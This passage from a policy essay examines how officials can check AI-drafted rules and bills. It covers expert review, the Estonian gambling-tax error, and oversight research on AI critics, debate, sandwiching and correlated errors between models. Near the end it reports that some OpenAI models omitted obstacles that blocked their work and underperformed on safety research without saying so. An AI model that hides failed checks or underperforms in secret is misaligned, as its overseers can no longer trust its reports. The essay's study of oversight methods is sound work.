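A rating can still come too late. The law firm Clarkslegal reports that the committee found eight of the 23 assessments for the Employment Rights Bill unfit, six of them for measures in the highest-impact group. The committee published this opinion as the bill entered its committee stage in Parliament. Before the bill became law in December 2025, the government replaced one of the criticised measures, protection against unfair dismissal from the first day of a job, with protection after six months. But it did so after defeats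 in the House of Lords and talks with employers and unions, so the red rating may have had little to do with the change.

On 13 July 2026 the environment department laid new regulations on biodiversity before Parliament. Three days later the Regulatory Policy Committee said in its *RPC statement* (2026) that it was still examining the evidence, which it had received on 11 June.

Ministers should also know that a green rating doesn't take into account the department's plan for checking whether a rule has worked. The committee grades those plans separately, and 16% were weak or very weak. A minister who looks only at the colour won't see that grade.

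### Expertise in the approver's own office

Outside reviewers serve many offices, so an approver may also want an adviser of her own. The U.S. Congress has fewer such advisers than it once did. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee that committee staffs are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, and that expert staff at Congress's research, audit and budget agencies have shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s (*Written Testimony of Dr. Beth Simone Noveck*).

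An office can hire experts, but it can't employ one in every subject. A Secretary of Transportation with a brake engineer, an acoustic engineer and an economist on her staff could still receive a rule about drones. Fellowships can bring in a wider range of expertise. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists and engineers in congressional offices for a year at a time since 1973. A fellow arrives with current knowledge but may leave around the time she has learned how a bill moves through Congress.

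An approver can also get expert help by asking outsiders a narrow question. Noveck helped create Peer-to-Patent, which asked the public whether a patent application described something that already existed. She says it produced usable evidence and little spam because people had to answer a specific question about a specific claim. A department could likewise ask rail engineers which routes are missing from the accident figures. That should produce better answers than asking what they think of the rule.

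Governments have put more effort into training, but mostly in how to use AI. In one year, Noveck's nonprofit, InnovateUS, trained more than 125,000 public servants in AI, innovation and public engagement. The House offered all its offices licences for Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026, and Microsoft began the training in February. Wilson, who runs training sessions, says House staff are still unsure what they are allowed to do with AI. She has asked for $1 million for a six-person training office.

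These figures count people and licences, so none of them shows that officials have become better at finding errors. A course can make an official quicker with Copilot without teaching her to notice a wrong definition, and it may make her trust the tool more. Vendors also have little reason to emphasise how often their products are wrong.

The experiments described earlier give some reason to prefer training in the subject, since experience helped the radiologists reject wrong suggestions. They give less support to courses on working with AI, because the West Point study couldn't separate the cadets' training from their other advantages. An afternoon's course may not make a competent reviewer, and a government could test this cheaply by giving staff a short draft with planted faults before the course and a similar one a month after it.

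The House drafting office already teaches something closer to what approvers need. Its attorneys teach congressional staff, mainly by drafting with them, how to read legislation and judge whether a bill does what the member intends. But Burke said the workload leaves too little time for this. If AI drafts add to the workload, the office will train fewer staff who could catch bad drafts before they arrive.

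A department could also name a reviewer who can refuse to approve a draft. For the brake rule, it would choose an engineer, publish her name and require her written approval of the safety analysis before the rule goes to the Secretary. Having her name on the document gives her a reason to review it carefully, and she can stop the rule by withholding approval. She also needs time, which a department could easily forget. At two minutes a page, a 200-page rule takes nearly seven hours to read once. Five rules a week would take 33 hours, without checking any figures. The department would have to limit how many rules it sends her and appoint more engineers if it wants to issue more.

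### Delay, cost and unelected power

Review takes time, and officials in a hurry will try to avoid it. Four weeks with an EU-style board would use up nearly all of the Transportation Department's 30-day target. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose the brake rule, if sound, would save railroads $52 million a year. A four-week delay would cost $4 million. If a serious fault would do $100 million of harm, the review is worth the delay if it has more than a 4% chance of catching such a fault. The same review of a change to a park's opening hours almost certainly isn't worth the delay.

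Expert review is harder to require in an emergency, because a government may have good reasons to act before anyone can review its analysis. But the government also decides what counts as an emergency. The European Commission cited urgency for its 2025 omnibus proposals, and the European Ombudsman criticised it for not properly justifying the urgency. Kergueno and colleagues warn that revised rules would let a single commissioner exempt a proposal from consultation. A better exemption would expire unless a full review followed within a set period, for example six months.

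Expert review costs a national government relatively little. The House drafting office asked for $18.4 million for the 2026 fiscal year, or about $700 for each of the roughly 26,000 bills and amendments a year that it prepared in the previous Congress. A city like Kingsland can't afford its own panel, but it could share one. If 20 cities split the cost of a planner at $120,000 a year, each pays $6,000 and gets about 80 hours of her time. That is enough to compare every zoning change with the existing code, though not to read every ordinance.

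The more serious objection is that a reviewer who knows far more than the minister can end up with real authority over the policy, just as a drafter can, though no voter chose her. Both scrutiny bodies try to avoid this by commenting on evidence and leaving the aims to politicians, but the line between the two isn't always clear. When the EU's board complains that a department has given weak reasons for legislating at all, it comes close to advising against the law.

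Secrecy makes this worse, because the board shows its opinions only to the Commission until the commissioners adopt the proposal. This is meant to protect frank discussion inside the Commission, but if a department quietly drops an idea after a negative opinion, the public may never learn that the board's experts contributed to that decision.

A reviewer with an absolute veto would be hard to defend in a democracy, but one whom a minister can silently ignore adds little. The EU's rule for second negative opinions avoids both problems by moving the decision up to a politician who can be held to account for it. A transport department could do the same, since a Secretary who doesn't understand brakes can see that her own engineer has refused to approve the safety analysis. She could issue the rule anyway, but she would have to publish the refusal and her reasons for overruling it.

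## Using AI to check AI drafts

A Secretary of Transportation can appoint a brake engineer to review safety analyses, but most city councils can't, and no department has enough engineers to review every draft a model could write. AI might fill part of that gap by breaking a question the approver can't answer, such as whether a brake rule is safe, into smaller ones she can, such as whether a table of accidents leaves out mountain routes. This is a form of scalable oversight, the term researchers use for methods that let people supervise AI work they couldn't judge unaided.

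These methods are hard to test on work that nobody can judge, because there is no way to tell whether they succeeded. Researchers therefore pick tasks on which the model is more capable than the non-expert participants but less capable than experts, an arrangement they call "sandwiching". The non-experts reach a judgment with the AI's help, and the experts, who know the right answer, grade it. The non-experts should do better than they would alone, and also better than they would by simply accepting the model's answers, since otherwise their review adds nothing.

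### Tools that check one thing

The simplest design checks one kind of claim. A program can look up every cited study in a library catalogue, or compare each cross-reference with the section it names. The US House of Representatives has a tool for changes to existing law, the Comparative Print Suite, which the Office of the Clerk opened to all House staff in October 2022.

Bills often amend a law through instructions such as "strike '1,000' and insert '1,500'", which mean little to a reader who doesn't have the law at hand. The software finds the citation to current law, applies the instruction to that text and displays the result. For a bill on railroad brakes, a member would see that railroads would have to inspect them every 1,500 miles instead of every 1,000.

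According to The Next Web, the tool returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House drafting office, told *Politico*, "There's no hallucinations." An error message shows a lay reader which clause needs a lawyer, whereas a chatbot might give a confident guess.

The tool can't show whether 1,500 miles is safe, or whether a member who wrote "deduction" wanted a credit. But a similar tool for cities could have caught that Kingsland has no "heavy industrial" district.

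### A second model that criticises the draft

A general-purpose model can look for many kinds of fault at once. Estonia's parliament meant to lower the tax on online gambling gradually from 6% to 4%, but the text it passed mentioned only games of skill. Online casinos offer games of chance, so they owed no tax for 2026, which cost the state about €2 million a month. In ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, the legislator Tanel Tein says a ministry comment introduced the words "skill games" in September. A correction removed them in November, but they reappeared in the version for the second reading.

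Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gave Claude and Gemini the existing law and the amendment and asked whether the two texts contained inconsistencies. *From Slip-Up to Solution* reports that both models immediately found the problem, which ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members and the president's office had missed. Within a day, Ilves had built a tool that runs the same kind of check on every bill before parliament. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to avoid errors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong*.

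Ilves's first test was easier than checking bills in practice. He knew that the amendment contained a mistake, and he gave the models the two texts they needed to find it. His tool reads the draft bills but not the laws they amend, and he admits that some of its "high risk" warnings are "very pedantic". If a checker raised 40 warnings about a bill and each took ten minutes to dismiss, staff would spend almost seven hours on them. A lay approver may also be unable to tell which warnings are pedantic.

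An AI critic also needs a correct description of what the draft is meant to do. *From Slip-Up to Solution* wrongly says that parliament meant to raise the gambling tax. A model given this description could have reported the cut to 4% as a fault.

Early experiments on AI critics used simpler material than policy drafts. In 2022 OpenAI researchers found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 the company trained a model to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer false bugs than the model did alone, which is a good reason to involve someone who can read code.

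More recent work often replaces the human judge with a weaker model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies judges that see a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about that answer. It also describes a 2025 study of oversight in four games, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. An agency that finds a critic useful this year shouldn't assume the same critic will work on next year's drafting model.

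### Two models that argue before a judge

An approver who can't judge a draft may be no better at judging a criticism of it. Debate, an oversight method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a reply to the criticism. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks one. The method depends on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending it. It automates the kind of argument between experts that Goldman thought a novice could learn from.

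In a 2022 test, short debates didn't help judges. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see and quote from it. Human judges then answered 88% of questions about the story correctly, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Another 2024 study found that when the debaters had no hidden text, weaker AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. So debate seems to help most when it gives the judge facts she can check. Debaters could quote from a rule's supporting documents in the same way, since few approvers will read all of them.

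The largest recent experiment with people had less encouraging results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five versions of the test, with 507 participants in total. The questions were about technologies that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words, and chose again. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one.

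| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the percentages imply that only 53 of 92 people chose correctly. Guessing would produce about 46 correct answers, and luck could plausibly explain the difference. Debate corrected many false beliefs but did not make people reliable judges. The group votes were more accurate, although Carro and colleagues calculated them from the answers of people who had taken part in other versions of the test. Discussion after the debate brought no further improvement.

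Confidence was more informative here than in some of the experiments described earlier. After a debate, only 28% of people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but 75% of them were right. An approver could use debate to sort questions, deciding the ones she feels sure about and sending the rest to an expert, though one in four of her confident decisions might still be wrong.

People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested judges with strong prior beliefs on claims about COVID-19. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

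A government that also automated the judge would have to test the particular model it planned to use, because debate may not help every model judge more accurately. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Questions the approver puts to the draft

An approver can also question a model directly, without special software. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 192 people two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave an answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always.

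Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. But the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of them. Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before they began. This made no clear difference overall but helped when the model was wrong, which is when an approver most needs help.

Recchia and colleagues then gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions, read GPT-4's answer to each and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its work. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%. GPT-4 had again been right 75% of the time, so the research did not improve accuracy, but it did make people more confident, even in wrong answers.

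These results cast doubt on a 2022 sandwiching experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a model did better than both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. Some of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. A council member who knows nothing about brakes can't contribute knowledge in this way.

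Some questions did work. In the first experiment, participants reached the right answer in 72 cases where the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model had changed to the right answer. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, so an approver should ask for things she can check elsewhere. For example, she could ask "Which rail routes are missing from the accident table?" rather than "Is this rule safe?", which invites reassurance. The question about routes should produce a list that she can send to a railroad inspector.

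### How far policy resembles a test question

Every question in these experiments had a right answer and usually only one alternative. A 200-page rule contains hundreds of claims, and its worst fault may be an omission. If one model defends the old inspection interval and another defends the new one, neither has a reason to suggest keeping the old interval on mountain routes only. The approver could ask both models to name the best option that neither is defending, but no published experiment appears to have tested this.

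Sandwiching also assumes that experts agree. Suppose three brake engineers would set the interval at 1,000, 1,200 and 1,500 miles. A researcher can't mark a council member's choice of 1,200 as correct, but could test whether the member understands why the engineers disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The COVID-19 experiment comes closest to a policy dispute, because the public disagreed about the claims, but it scored each answer as right or wrong.

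No expert can grade a choice between values, such as how much freight delay to accept to prevent a derailment. A debate between AI models may show what each side would gain and lose, but one model being more persuasive doesn't settle what the public should want.

### Wider attention for legislators and courts

Nicholas Caputo thinks AI could make government easier to oversee. He says Congress and the courts seldom have the time or knowledge to judge the substance of an agency's decisions, so they check its procedure instead. But the procedures meant to make government accountable have themselves become hard to follow. The US government, for example, took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Caputo wants a "scrutable" state, whose decisions outsiders can understand.

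For Congress, Caputo proposes a system that holds the full record of every major rule. An aide could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate or what alternatives the agency considered, and get answers with links to the documents. The system could also alert members to rules that affect their interests. He calls this an "attention multiplier" because it would let a small staff examine more rules.

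It could also reveal value choices hidden in technical work. Suppose the brake rule would save railroads $52 million a year and cause three more deaths. If the agency values each life at $13 million, the deaths count as $39 million and the rule passes its cost-benefit test. At $18 million, they count as $54 million and the rule fails. A legislator can have a view on that assumption without knowing any engineering, but she may never learn of it if she reads only that the benefits exceed the costs. She still has to rely on someone else for the estimate of three deaths.

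For courts, Caputo proposes "deference to audit". An agency that uses AI would keep a file on the system's purpose, test results, known weaknesses and updates, and have independent auditors verify it. If the audit met set standards, judges would presume the technical parts of the agency's decision were reasonable, but challengers could still point to specific flaws. This would give agencies a reason to test their models, which current law mostly doesn't do. But a particular rule can still be wrong despite a good audit, because the audit shows how the drafting model usually performs.

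The proposal depends on reducing the effort of oversight relative to the work it covers. Caputo argues that verifying work generally takes less effort than producing it, and accepts that his plan fails if audits grow as fast as the systems they examine. Relins and Birks would dispute the general claim, since some analysis takes as much effort to check as to do. Caputo also concedes that an agency could design its explanations to favour the result it wants, that vendors could gain leverage over agencies, and that AI can't make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to. He would keep decisions about values with people and use AI only to show what those decisions are.

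### Faults that both models miss

A drafting model and a checking model with similar training may miss the same faults. Suppose a draft has ten faults and the checker catches 80% of those it can detect. The second column of figures assumes that neither model can detect five of the ten.

| | Checker can see all ten | Checker can see five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults it reports | 8 | 4 |
| Faults left in the draft | 2 | 6 |
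| Faults the approver would expect to be left | 2 | 1 |

The last row is the dangerous one because the draft with more remaining faults gets the shorter list of problems. An approver who knows about the 80% rate and sees four reported faults will infer that the draft had five, so she will expect one more when six remain.

Another checker with the same blind spots would barely help. It would have an 80% chance of catching the one remaining visible fault, leaving 5.2 faults on average, and adding more such checkers would never remove the five hidden ones. A different model that could detect half of the hidden faults, with the same 80% catch rate on all the faults it could detect, would leave 3.2 on average.

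Buying the checker from another company may help, but less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would produce 33%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. So when the drafting and checking models are both wrong, they will often agree, and the approver may mistake this for confirmation. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

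*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for making judgments make correlated errors. Some of this correlation may come from disagreement among the human raters who supplied the right answers, rather than from the models' shared training, but the data couldn't separate the two.

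Diversity among AI judges still has some value. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion was more likely to correct a mistake than to spread one.

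An agency can measure what its AI checker misses by having experts review a sample of drafts. Suppose an engineer reads 20 drafts without seeing the checker's reports and finds 50 faults, of which the checker had found 30. The checker's catch rate on faults that an engineer can see is then 60%. Sorting the 20 missed faults by type would show where the agency still needs human reviewers.

Planted faults take less expert time once somebody has written them. An agency could insert 20 into old drafts, four each of invented sources, legal errors, unsuitable local terms, bad predictions and missing options. A checker that caught all of the first three kinds and none of the last two would also score 60%, but the agency would know to have a person check the predictions and look for missing options. People should write the faults, preferably from mistakes that officials have corrected, because a model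 may invent only the kinds that models can detect. The agency should also keep the faults secret and replace them regularly, so that they don't enter a model's training data.

### Who judges the checker

A department that wants a rule in 30 days also chooses the reviewing model and writes its instructions. It could ask for "serious legal problems only" and receive a clean report on a rule with a false estimate of derailments. The approver should see those instructions along with the report. Better still, someone who doesn't share the department's deadline should choose the reviewing model. A legislature, a rail union or a newspaper can run its own model on a published draft, as Ilves did.

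An AI checker may also report no problems even though its check failed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these models sometimes failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. A checker should therefore list which documents it opened and which claims it couldn't verify, and ordinary software should record which files the checker opened so that staff can compare the record with the list.

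Caputo would divide the auditing among units inside agencies, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal agencies for Congress), and a central office for the most important systems. He acknowledges that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review. Outside auditors are more independent, but if they use another language model to test the checker, that model may have the same blind spots as the checker.

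At some point a person has to compare the AI checker's findings with a source other than a model's output, such as a statute, a noise measurement or, for Kingsland's backflow fee, the water superintendent's memory.
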